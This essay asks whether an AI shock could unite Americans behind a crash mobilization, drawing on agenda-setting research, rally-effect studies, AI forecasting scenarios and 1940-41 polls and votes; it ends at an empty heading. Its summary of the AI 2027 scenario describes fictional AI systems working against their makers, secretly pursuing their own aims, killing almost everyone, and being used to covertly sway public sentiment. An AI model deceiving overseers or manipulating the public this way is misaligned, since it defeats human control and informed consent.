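# Whether an AI capability shock could produce a Pearl Harbor-style consensus for national mobilization

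## What counts as a shock, a consensus and a mobilization

Some forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) include a moment when a government stops treating AI as an industry and starts treating it as a national emergency. An AI system does something frightening, or a rival country pulls ahead, and politicians and voters who had agreed on little unite behind a crash effort. The usual comparison is with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, which ended the American argument over entering the Second World War almost overnight. Whether an AI event could do the same is a political question about who would agree, to what, and for how long. It arises mainly for the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based and any large government programme needs money from Congress.

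The words "shock", "consensus" and "mobilization" are all loose enough to make the answer come out either way, so they need definitions first.

### Three kinds of AI shock

A capability shock is a sudden public event that changes what people believe AI can do, or who they believe leads in it. One kind is a demonstration, in which a company shows a system doing something most people thought out of reach, as OpenAI did when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Another is evidence that a rival leads, such as a Chinese system that outperforms every American one. A third kind is an incident in which an AI system causes harm, or someone uses one to cause it, for example by shutting down a hospital's computers.

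Real events mix these kinds of shock. An AI system that broke into a power company's network would cause an incident and demonstrate an ability, and if its makers were Chinese, it would also be evidence about a rival. The distinction still matters because each kind gives a politician who wants to act a different case to make. A demonstration has no victims or enemy, while a rival's lead provides an adversary but no casualties. An incident has victims, but the cause may well be an American company or an unintended fault. An armed attack like Pearl Harbor has casualties, an enemy and a date, which is one reason to be careful about comparing other shocks to it.

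### Degrees of mobilization

Mobilization means that a state redirects money, firms and people to one urgent purpose. The extent varies, so a claim that a past shock "worked" is vague unless it includes how far the government went. The scale below is a working tool for comparing cases, not a standard measure from political science.

1. Speeches and new offices. A president can usually manage these alone, and they cost little.
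2. Emergency spending. Congress has to vote for it, but if the government borrows the money, few voters feel the cost at once.
3. A crash programme with relaxed rules. The government sets a deadline, tolerates waste and suspends some of its ordinary procedures for buying, testing or licensing. People who relied on those procedures lose something.
4. Compulsion of firms and people. The government tells companies what to make and whom to supply, rations materials, or conscripts.

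The steps need not come in order, since a president may already hold powers of compulsion under an old law and use them without a new vote. The scale also doesn't measure money, since a very large appropriation can pass with less argument than a small draft, because the draft takes something from identifiable people who can object. A Pearl Harbor-style mobilization means step four, and a government that has created an office and passed a spending bill is still far from it.

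### Agreement to do what?

Consensus means agreement across the parties and the public on what to do. The evidence for it is votes in Congress, opinion polls and how long the agreement lasts. Consensus is a stricter standard than salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people name as most important. Abortion or immigration, for example, can rank very high even when the country disagrees about what to do.

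Consensus also has a direction, since people may agree to race, agree to restrain AI, or agree only that something must be done. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and damages a bank. One senator concludes that the United States needs stronger AI for defence, and needs it before China gets it. Another concludes that companies must stop training such systems until someone can show that they are safe. Both can vote for a commission of inquiry, and a poll on whether the government should "do more" will count them as agreeing, but they agree only that something must be done. Restraint can also reach the higher levels of the scale, because a government can compel firms to stop as readily as to produce, but it would be a different programme with different supporters. The Pearl Harbor analogy, as the forecasts use it, depends on agreement to race.

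### Focusing events and policy windows

The most widely used account of how an event turns into a law comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write in their survey of the research that he designed it for ambiguous situations, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way; AI fits that description fairly well.

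Kingdon divided policymaking into three mostly separate streams, described in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists draft and circulate whether or not anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of the partisan make-up of government, the preferences of interest groups and the "national mood", meaning what elected officials believe the public wants. Occasionally the streams meet and a policy window opens: officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal is available, and politicians have a motive to adopt it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that many windows open but most close before anyone can use them, because attention shifts to another problem before officials have had time to work out options from scratch. Advocates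 therefore have to prepare their solutions in advance.

A focusing event can draw attention to a problem. Statistics and reviews of existing programmes can too, but often too weakly. Kingdon counted crises, symbols that catch on and even a policymaker's personal experience as focusing events, which Birkland (2018) argues was too broad. DeLeo and colleagues adopt a narrower definition that Thomas Birkland offered in 1997. A *potential* focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. Birkland included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

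AI shocks fit some parts of this definition better than others. Possible future harm counts, so a demonstration alone could qualify. But AI companies often see a new ability in their own tests before the public hears of it, and they tend to release improvements in modest steps, which makes the change less sudden. The possible harm may also not be concentrated in a particular place or occupation.

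The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 opened a window for legislation. It broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills. Such windows are short, so lawmakers had to act while the disaster and the clean-up still held public attention. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings also seize attention but seldom change policy, because the issue is bitterly contested. Everyone agrees that the shooting was terrible, but advocates on each side flood the debate with their own account of the problem and how to solve it.

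Research suggests that severe, sudden events have more force, and that framing and the institutions already in charge of the field also make a difference. Suddenness helps most when officials can plausibly claim that no one could have foreseen the event, since they can then blame chance instead of human failure. That claim would be hard to make about AI after years of public warnings. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that single events rarely open a window for policy change and that experience of a problem has to accumulate first. If so, a series of moderate AI incidents might matter more than a single spectacular one.

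The response to a shock depends on who is organised. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) covers natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of these events changed which issues dominated their field, and interest groups then often worked to widen the issue or contain it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds a reason why policy often stays the same anyway. It draws on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who used the term "policy monopoly" for a stable arrangement that controls both the definition of an issue and access to the institutions that handle it. Policy cannot change until the monopoly breaks. Even a new law may change little, since many laws that follow a disaster simply send more money to existing agencies, which is step two on the scale above.

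### The rally effect

Agenda research explains how a problem gets attention, but the hope of national unity rests on the rally effect, a short-lived rise in support for a leader during an international crisis. The political scientist John Mueller defined it in 1970, in a study of presidential popularity from Truman to Johnson. *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Murray 2017) lists Mueller's conditions: the event had to be international, involve the United States and particularly the president directly, and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". Presidents generally lose popularity as their terms go on, and Mueller treated rallies as interruptions of that decline. Besides military events, he counted summits and dramatic technological developments, such as the Soviet satellite Sputnik.

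A Chinese breakthrough in AI could therefore meet Mueller's conditions, but an accident at an American AI company would not unless a foreign government was involved.

Early studies put the typical rally at 5 to 7 percentage points. Later researchers suspected that these studies had picked memorable crises, so they used lists of events that other scholars had compiled independently, and found smaller effects. Murray reports that Lian and Oneal found an average change of zero for major American deployments of force short of combat from 1950 to 1984, and only 2 to 3 points for the well-publicised ones. Oneal and Bryan found 1.4 points across 41 crises. Baker and Oneal found about 3.5 points for disputes that arose in a time of crisis while the country was not already at war, and concluded that a president could not expect more than 5 even in favourable conditions. The exception was full-scale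 wars, which made up 2% of their cases and consistently produced large rallies.

Outside the United States, the average rally effect may even be negative. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2022) used 34,118 survey responses and found that 46 militarized disputes on average lowered the approval of leaders in 27 countries. All these later datasets consist of military disputes and uses of force, so they provide very little evidence about technological shocks like those Mueller included.

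Large rallies fade as well. Gallup put George H. W. Bush's approval at 59% in January 1991, 89% in February after victory in the Gulf War, and 61% by October. The longest rally on record followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, but George W. Bush's approval had fallen from a peak of 90% to 68% by November 2002.

That rally was also the largest, but approval of a leader is different from agreement on a programme. Baum, in *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon* (2002), asks why Bush gained 35 points within days of the attacks, from 51% to 86%, while Franklin Roosevelt gained only 12 after Pearl Harbor. Baum argues that a president wins few converts in his own party, where most people already approve of him. The converts are mainly opposition supporters and independents who disapproved only mildly, and Roosevelt, who stood at 72% before the attack, had few such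 people left to win. Yet the far larger mobilization followed Roosevelt's smaller rally.

Scholars disagree about why people rally. Early scholars thought it was a patriotic reflex. Richard Brody objected that similar events had produced opposite results. The president's approval fell when North Korea seized an American ship and its crew, but rose when Cambodia later did the same. He argued instead that rallies depend on news coverage. In a sudden crisis the president has nearly all the information, so opposition leaders keep quiet or offer vague support to avoid being proved wrong. Reporters mostly relay the debate among officials in Washington, so coverage becomes unusually favourable, and part of the public concludes that the president is doing well. If opposition leaders keep criticising the president, no rally occurs.

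Brody's explanation dominated until September 2001, although Suzanne Parker had already found evidence from the Gulf War that it could not easily explain. Approval of Congress, trust in government and optimism about the economy had all risen along with the president's approval, and silence from the president's critics hardly accounts for that. After September 11 the same pattern returned on a larger scale, and most scholars came to combine the two accounts, using patriotism to explain why a large rally starts and the opposition's behaviour to explain how long it lasts. In a grave crisis people identify with the nation, and opposition leaders hold back partly because they fear a public backlash. As the threat recedes, party loyalties return, criticism resumes and the rally fades.

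The 2026 war with Iran produced no rally. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28. President Trump's average approval in the *New York Times* tracker was 41% just before the attack and 39% by April 7. CISSM's *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (2026), a review of the polling from a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that support for the war approached 50% in some early polls but declined after the first week. Majorities thought that the government had not exhausted diplomacy. Georgetown University's *Does U.S. Public Opinion Support President Trump on the War in Iran* points to the lack of preparation, noting that the White House spent months making its case before the wars of 1991 and 2003, and that rallies need signals from leaders that cross party lines.

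The information condition looks especially hard to meet for AI. In a military crisis the president knows things that others do not, but the company that built an AI system may know more about a crisis involving it than the White House does. Outside researchers may also contradict both within hours, so the quiet first days that Brody describes would be less likely.

### The selection problem

The shrinking rally estimates are a small example of a selection problem that affects the whole subject. People asked to name historical shocks will say Pearl Harbor, Sputnik and September 11 because governments acted afterwards. Such a list includes only shocks that led governments to act. It may show that mobilizations usually follow a shock, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how often a shock leads to mobilization. Morris (2026), a polling analyst, reviewed American conflicts since the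 Second World War and found only a handful that clearly raised a president's approval.

The remedy is to select shocks by features that people could see at the time, and to count the failures along with the successes. The drawback is that an independently compiled list of disputes is full of minor deployments that most Americans barely noticed, so an average near zero is weak evidence about a truly extraordinary event. Someone who expects an AI shock to unite the country can fairly reply that it would belong with the 2% of cases that were full-scale wars. That may be right, but it has to be argued for the particular shock, because those wars are too few to support a statistical estimate and they involved combat against an enemy.

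## How AI scenarios expect governments to mobilize

Because there are so few comparable cases, people who expect an AI emergency usually describe it in a scenario, a sequence of invented events in which each should follow plausibly from the one before. Two American scenarios describe the federal government in some detail, and they differ on how much agreement a crash effort would need.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

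Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had studied how to control AI systems smarter than people as part of a team at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is a book-length series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. In the fourth essay, *The Project*, he forecasts that the United States government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thinks the country will need one, but his main claim is that it will happen whether or not anyone likes it.

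Aschenbrenner expected AI to earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2025 or 2026, and to outdo people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would start widely automating software engineering and other office jobs. Leading scientists, executives and government officials would gradually agree that AGI was close as they saw results instead of relying on extrapolation.

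The first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" would come along the way. An AI system might help a novice make a biological weapon, or break into critical computer systems on its own. China would probably have launched a large effort by then, and Americans would discover that Chinese agents had infiltrated the leading US companies. Aschenbrenner thinks this discovery is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger, because every member of Congress would have a strong opinion about it.

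Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts that the mood in Washington will turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. Pentagon officials and members of Congress in closed briefings will begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The government will then take charge. A few hundred researchers will move to a secure site, Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the United States will form a coalition with other democracies. Aschenbrenner doesn't think this has to mean outright nationalization. He expects the companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and to work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

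On the four-step scale above, this is a crash programme with an enormous appropriation. Aschenbrenner also writes of putting the economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions of AI chips, which would be hard to do without some compulsion. Yet in his account scientists, executives and officials reach the consensus, and voters hardly appear. Congress would still have to appropriate the trillions, and he doesn't explain how alarm among insiders would produce a majority in both houses.

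Aschenbrenner relies instead on two analogies, one of which is the Covid pandemic. In late February and early March 2020 he was sure a disaster was coming, while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The episode shows that Congress can spend quickly in an emergency, but not whether the agreement behind the spending will last.

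The other analogy is the atomic bomb itself. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb might be possible, but other scientists dismissed the possibility as remote. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter that Szilard had drafted, and the government then set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which achieved little. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 (about $135,000 in today's money) to support his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Szilard blamed the authorities for at least a year's delay.

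The Manhattan Project is an odd precedent for a national consensus. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about it, and he recommends against repeating that secrecy. Szilard and his colleagues had to persuade the President and a few officials, not voters. The full-scale effort also began in the same month as the attack on Pearl Harbor, so it doesn't show whether agreement among scientists would have been enough in peacetime.

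Aschenbrenner acknowledges that mobilization could go badly. He calls Washington dysfunctional and expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". He says much depends on how the consensus forms and on which warning shots come first, meaning AI events that reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act. Officials may not understand the situation until AI systems are already speeding up AI research, and he is not confident that a government project would be competent. These caveats are sensible, but they make the forecast hard to test before its deadline, because another year of government inaction would also be consistent with it.

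### AI 2027: mobilization without agreement

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a national effort that goes ahead although most of the public dislikes it. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is another former OpenAI researcher. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose successive AI systems (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) take over more and more of the company's research. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

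In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department in February 2027. AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities, and someone suggests nationalizing the company. The President defers to advisers from the technology industry, who argue that this would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. He adds some security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract and postpones anything bigger. OpenBrain tries to stay on good terms with the executive branch because almost nobody else could stop it. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

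Then Chinese spies steal Agent-2. This is the story's nearest equivalent to Pearl Harbor, since it is a hostile act by a known enemy on a particular date, but it leads to escalation without a national debate. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, the President authorizes cyberattacks on the leading Chinese project, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. Congress does not vote on anything. The public also seems not to learn of the theft, which would mean it is not a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

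Over the summer, officials' and voters' views of AI diverge further. By August the mood among the few officials with access is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War, and they concentrate on beating China. The public sees AI as a plot by big technology companies to steal its jobs. When OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of its newest system in July, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance to placate the public, and continues the race with China.

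In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo suggesting that Agent-4 is working against its makers. It is the most public shock in the story, and it turns people against AI. The technology industry and the intelligence agencies insist that America has to get there first, but Congress doesn't believe them and issues subpoenas. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say their top priority is stopping AI. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. That is a high share for any issue, but most people still name something else, and those who name AI disagree about whether the government should shut it down or race faster.

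In AI 2027, the government amends its contract with OpenBrain to create a joint Oversight Committee. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. The committee then votes 6 to 4 on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has a different ending for each result. The committee's ten members therefore make a decision that Congress and the public would make in a Pearl Harbor-style story.

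In one ending, the committee continues AI development. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans favour negotiating, but the President sides with OpenBrain's leaders, who see no reason to stop while they are winning. In 2028 the government creates special economic zones, where AI directs the building of factories and ordinary regulations don't apply. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars and very high pay attracts workers who have lost their jobs, so the government doesn't need a huge appropriation or a draft. Public hostility fades only once the economy is booming and most senior officials are taking advice from a superhuman AI system that secretly has its own aims, and AI systems later kill almost everyone.

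In the other ending, the committee slows down and the government does use compulsion. The President invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives him powers over private industry for national defence, to shut down five rival companies' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. This works politically and legally because the rivals' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in return for a share of control over the merged project. Special economic zones follow in this ending too. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts to buy car factories and convert them to make robots, which resembles the industrial conversion of the Second World War except that a company pays for it.

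The slowdown doesn't satisfy the public either. Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, and populists across the political spectrum demand tighter controls. In March 2028 most voters want AI to stop, while every presidential candidate promises some mix of beating China and staying safe. Opinion turns in the summer, after the United States and China agree to a treaty. By then OpenBrain has also released an AI system with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, wins easily in November.

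In both endings of *AI 2027*, broad public approval comes after the mobilization, and AI systems help produce that approval. The scenario is therefore a poor source for the claim that a frightening event would unite the country behind a race, especially since its one large public shock has the opposite effect.

### What the two scenarios have to assume

| | *The Project* | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
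|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Becomes alarmed about AI and China, or at least does not obstruct the project | Stays hostile for about a year without managing to stop the race, and comes round later |
| **Congress** | Votes trillions of dollars in time to matter | Issues subpoenas and pays displaced workers, but neither funds the project nor blocks it |
| **President** | Puts the government in charge of private AI development | Works through contracts and existing powers, against public opinion if necessary |
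| **Firms** | Merge more or less voluntarily and accept military-style security | The leader accepts joint oversight; in one ending its rivals trade their computing power for a share of control |

Aschenbrenner's scenario requires more from Congress. A project that begins in 2027 or 2028 and reaches its goal by 2030 also has to survive a presidential election, so the agreement behind it can't be a rally that fades within a year.

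*AI 2027* requires far less agreement than Aschenbrenner's scenario, but it does require that nobody who could cut off money, refuse a permit or win an injunction does so in time. Neither ending includes a vote to create the special economic zones, although suspending federal and state rules over large areas would normally take legislation. The firms also have more power than in Aschenbrenner's scenario. Industry advisers talk the President out of nationalization, employees save the chief executive's job, and rival companies need concessions before they join.

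The Defense Production Act seems to let the government compel companies without a new vote. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would follow if the government took direct control of AGI development. The Act lets the executive compel companies to accept national defence contracts, and lets it control the distribution of essential materials and services. Read literally, this might allow the government to monopolize computing power and in effect ban the most advanced AI training anywhere else. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that whether this is feasible remains contentious, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If so, a president could give the order first but would need political support soon afterwards to sustain it.

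### The argument over timing

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) appeared in Lawfare, a national-security publication, two months after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and was a reply to it. Kannegieter mainly attacked the forecast of AGI by 2027. He argued that language models couldn't reason, that high-quality training data might run out, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by 2060.

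Some of that evidence is now out of date. Kannegieter noted that the best AI score on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC was 43%, against a human average of 84%. Later models, starting with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, have passed that average on the same version of the test. The newer scores don't prove Aschenbrenner's dates right, but doubts about those dates now have to rest on other evidence.

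Kannegieter warns, independently of the scores, that leaders who believe a contest is existential and will be over in a few years can justify almost anything, including nationalizing companies, restricting foreign researchers and banning some models. He compares this to the red scares of the Cold War and to the domino theory, which led the United States to support coups in Latin America and to fight in Vietnam.

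Kannegieter and Aschenbrenner both think that leaders who believe AGI is close are likely to take drastic action, though Kannegieter worries that they would do so too readily. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the President and his advisers agree by May 2027 that AGI is probably imminent but still disagree about what that implies. That disagreement is plausible, since AI is the kind of ambiguous problem that Kingdon designed his account to explain.

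### A partnership on the model of 1940

Other writers start from 1940, the year before Pearl Harbor. In Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium, a federally chartered body with a private-sector majority on its board. It would speed up permitting and the supply of power, fund research that no single firm would pay for, and keep federal purchasing competitive. Member firms would match the government's money, and Congress would have to renew the arrangement every five years.

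Pham argues that every major public-private partnership in American history came out of a geopolitical crisis. In Pham's three examples, the Axis advance led to the War Production Board, Sputnik led to the research agency DARPA, and Japan's success in semiconductors led to SEMATECH, a consortium of fourteen American chip firms. These examples have the same selection problem, since they include only crises that ended in a partnership. The War Production Board is also an awkward model for acting before an attack, because Roosevelt created it in January 1942, the month after Pearl Harbor.

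SEMATECH grew out of a slow decline rather than a single event. American chipmakers had been losing market share, and a 1987 Defense Science Board report warned that the military was coming to depend on foreign chips. This was enough to win federal support, but the support was modest. The consortium had a budget of $200 million a year, and the member firms paid half.

Pham argues that Congress could support mobilization because it benefits particular constituencies, even without fear as a motive. He notes that tariffs and railway grants in the late nineteenth century survived two generations of populist opposition for this reason. His consortium would benefit districts with data centres and power lines, places that depend on defence contracts, and research universities across most states. This explains more concretely than Aschenbrenner does why members would vote for mobilization, and such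 support could last longer than a rally in public opinion. It also invites the objection Pham considers most serious, that interest groups will capture the programme. He proposes audits, competitive contracts and expiry dates to prevent this, but the members of Congress who benefit from the spending would decide whether to let it expire.

### Later revisions and Plan A

In April 2026 Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for an AI that can automate a leading company's coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *AI 2027* such an AI arrives in March 2027, seven months before the leak. If the same interval held, the leak would come around the start of 2029, just as a new president took office. That president could blame the previous administration, and might find it easier to change course than one who had spent two years defending the race.

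Progress could also be too slow to cause an emergency. In "The Plateau", one of the five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI*, a shortage of data holds AI back and American investment stalls.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the newest scenario from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare.

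In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes the politics of a new scenario he helped write. Several "Mythos moments", a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, convince the US government that events are spiralling out of control. Analysts warn that China will pull ahead if America slows down alone, so the President proposes that both countries track their AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. It takes more than one shock to produce this restraint, which fits the research suggesting that experience of a problem has to accumulate before policy changes.

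Alexander does not claim that Washington would behave this way. He writes that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country acts in its own interest. That is fair in a recommendation, but it means Plan A is not evidence that an American president could win support for such a deal. Alexander raises the question of political will when he discusses the reforms of the 2030s. He answers that voters, politicians and journalists will by then have trustworthy AI forecasters to show them where each policy leads, but those forecasters would come too late to help with the original agreement.

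He also cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape what follows. This is close to Kingdon's idea of a policy window, and it is a better reason for publishing Plan A than any prediction about public opinion. A frightened government could now adopt either a detailed proposal for restraint or one of the proposals for a race.

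Plan A also allows for the possibility that agreement may not last. Alexander points to the START and New START arms treaties, which held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. In the scenario, the United States and China therefore aim to get what they need from their deal within a decade or two. The Iran deal is the more worrying precedent because one American president negotiated it and the next abandoned it.

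## Pearl Harbor and Korea: mobilization after an armed attack

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Americans had already been arguing about the war, and paying to prepare for it, for a year and a half. The usual account, in which the attack alone turned a reluctant country into a fully mobilized one, leaves out this period. With the polls and congressional votes from those months, we can separate what people had already accepted from what they accepted only after the attack. The Korean War allows a similar comparison because officials wrote a rearmament plan two months before North Korea invaded the South, and the President had not funded it by the time of the invasion.

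### Arming after the fall of France

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and the French asked for an armistice within six weeks. Although nobody had attacked the United States, by late May 90% of Americans with an opinion wanted larger armed forces, according to Teaching American History's *Gallup Polls January 1940-January 1941*. Congress had already set aside $2 billion for the armed forces over the next twelve months, and 86% approved of adding another billion. Three-quarters said they would pay a special tax for it. Republicans backed the increase almost as strongly as Democrats (83% against 93%).

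In June the House voted 316 to 0 for what became the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorized an expansion of the fleet by about 70%. Roosevelt signed it in July. Both parties and the public had reached a consensus without an attack on the country, but only on arming.

The draft divided people much more. In early June Gallup's respondents split evenly on whether every able-bodied man of 20 should serve for a year, and men aged 21 to 29 opposed it 59% to 41%. Congress passed the first peacetime draft in American history that September, but the House vote was 263 to 149, as Richard Turner (1940) reported in *House OK On Draft By 263 To 149 Vote*. House Republicans opposed it by more than two to one. To pass the bill, its supporters accepted the limits listed in The Pittsburgh Press' *Record on defense bills* (1941): draftees would serve for one year, the army could not send them beyond the Western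 Hemisphere except to American territories, and it could hold no more than 900,000 of them at a time.

Roosevelt was just as cautious with industry. According to the historian Alan Gropman, Roosevelt revived a defence advisory commission under a 1916 law, which spared him a vote in Congress. The commission had no chairman and no power to make decisions. Manufacturers were reluctant to build plants for a war that might not come, so two of the commission's members and advisers devised a tax break that let firms write off new munitions factories over five years. The measure passed the Senate Finance Committee by 11 votes to 10, in the same month that Roosevelt signed the navy bill.

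### Helping Britain without entering the war

Gallup repeatedly asked whether it was more important to keep out of the war or to help England win, even at the risk of getting into it. He also asked whether people wanted the United States to enter. The first set of figures below comes from Gallup (1941), *Stay out of Europe's 'shooting war' but help Great Britain, voters say*, and the second mainly from Teaching American History and Time's *War & Peace*.

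| | Help England, even at the risk of war | Enter the war |
|---|---|---|
| **May 1940** | 36% | 7% |
| **June 1940** | 36% | 19% |
| **July 1940** | 39% | 15% |
| **September 1940** | 52% | 17% |
| **December 1940 to January 1941** | 60–68% | 12% |
| **March to April 1941** | 67% | 17–19% |

The wording of the second question varied, and pollsters of the time filled quotas instead of drawing random samples, so the trends are more reliable than the exact levels. Opinion on helping Britain reversed within eight months, while support for entering the war stayed below a fifth. According to the Pew Research Center, when Gallup polled every state in 1941, support for entering the war was highest in Florida, at only 35%. Gallup's respondents explained both views by saying that helping Britain was the best chance of staying out of the war.

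Eric Rauchway (2025), in *Historians and the isolationists*, shows that scholars can describe the United States as isolationist or interventionist depending on which poll question they quote. He also cites a question from November 1941, when 70% of respondents said they would favour war with Germany if the nation's leaders and military advisers said it was the only way to defeat Germany. Rauchway takes this as willingness to follow the administration's judgment.

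Answers to a hypothetical question may overstate the public's willingness to fight. In February 1940, 23% of respondents said that the United States should declare war and send its forces if Germany appeared to be defeating England and France. By the end of May, Germany did appear to be defeating them, but only 7% wanted to declare war and send forces. People may agree to fight under a condition they don't expect to arise, or change their minds when they see what fighting would involve.

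With Lend-Lease, the programme for supplying Britain with weapons it could no longer pay for, these half-commitments became law. Roosevelt presented it as a peace measure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Lend-Lease Act*. Wendell Willkie, the Republican he had just beaten for the presidency, supported it, but Senator Burton Wheeler, a Democrat, said it would "plow under every fourth American boy". The House passed the bill in February 1941 by 260 votes to 165, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, and the Senate passed it in March by 60 to 31. Despite Willkie's support, House Republicans voted against it by more than five to one.

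Much of the opposition to Lend-Lease gave way once the bill had passed both chambers. *Lend-Lease Act and Agreements* records that the House accepted the Senate's changes by 317 to 71. The House then approved the first $7 billion by 337 to 55, and Republican leaders voted for the money, according to the Associated Press article *Seven Billions Fund To Aid Britain Approved By House* (1941). The Senate approved it by 67 to 9. Some opponents evidently preferred to fund a policy they had failed to stop, perhaps because refusing the money would have looked like abandoning Britain after promising to help.

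Keeping the army's draftees was harder, since their year of service would begin to run out in the autumn. The Pittsburgh Press' *Fish called draft extension plan a 'conspiracy for war'* (1941) reported that the House Republican Hamilton Fish called the administration's request to keep them longer part of "a gigantic conspiracy" to take the country into war. The Senate approved the extension by 45 to 30. The House approved it on 12 August 1941 by 203 to 202, according to the tally sheet that the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center displays online. The army could then keep its men for another 18 months.

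That margin makes the House look slightly closer to dismantling the army than it was. Earlier the same day, a motion to send the resolution back to committee had failed 215 to 190, according to Voteview, so at least a dozen members who voted against the extension had not voted to send it back. Still, less than four months before Pearl Harbor, half the House was unwilling to vote to keep the existing army together.

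### What the attack changed

Japan's attack on 7 December killed more than 2,300 Americans and put eight battleships out of action. The next day the Senate voted for war by 82 to 0 and the House by 388 to 1. The one dissenter was Jeannette Rankin, a Montana Republican who had also opposed entering the First World War. In the following week, 97% of Americans told Gallup they approved of declaring war on Japan, and 84% thought Roosevelt had done everything he should have to prevent it. The America First Committee, the largest organization opposed to intervention, which claimed 800,000 members, decided on 11 December to dissolve. It maintained that its policies could have kept the country out of war, but urged its followers to support the war effort.

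On 18 December the Senate voted 79 to 2 to make more men liable for military service and register the nation's manpower, as Voteview records. Congress also extended soldiers' service for the duration of the war. The First War Powers Act, which became law the day of the Senate vote, let the President reorganize federal agencies, make contracts without competitive bidding and censor communications with foreign countries. In March 1942 the Second War Powers Act gave the government broad power to requisition property and decide which firms received scarce materials.

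Car production illustrates the difference Pearl Harbor made. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the office responsible for prices and civilian supply, ordered cuts in future car production to save steel. The industrialists at the rival Office of Production Management objected, and Roosevelt gave them control of civilian supply. Gropman concludes that it was not yet politically possible for the President to ask civilians and their suppliers for sacrifices. After the attack, the government began rationing tyres in January 1942, stopped civilian car production in February, and began rationing sugar and petrol that spring.

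The agreement on winning the war lasted until victory, but ordinary politics continued. Republicans gained more than 40 House seats in November 1942. In 1944 Roosevelt asked for a national service law that would let the government direct civilian workers. Congress never enacted one, although the government had already conscripted millions of men.

Steven Casey (2021), in *The Paradox of Pearl Harbor*, argues that the attack united the country but led many Americans to concentrate on Japan, although Roosevelt's strategy was to defeat Germany first. In 1942, 53% named Japan as the chief enemy and 34% named Germany, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Sunday in December*. A shock can create consensus against whoever caused it even if the government considers someone else the greater danger.

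### Why the opposition ended

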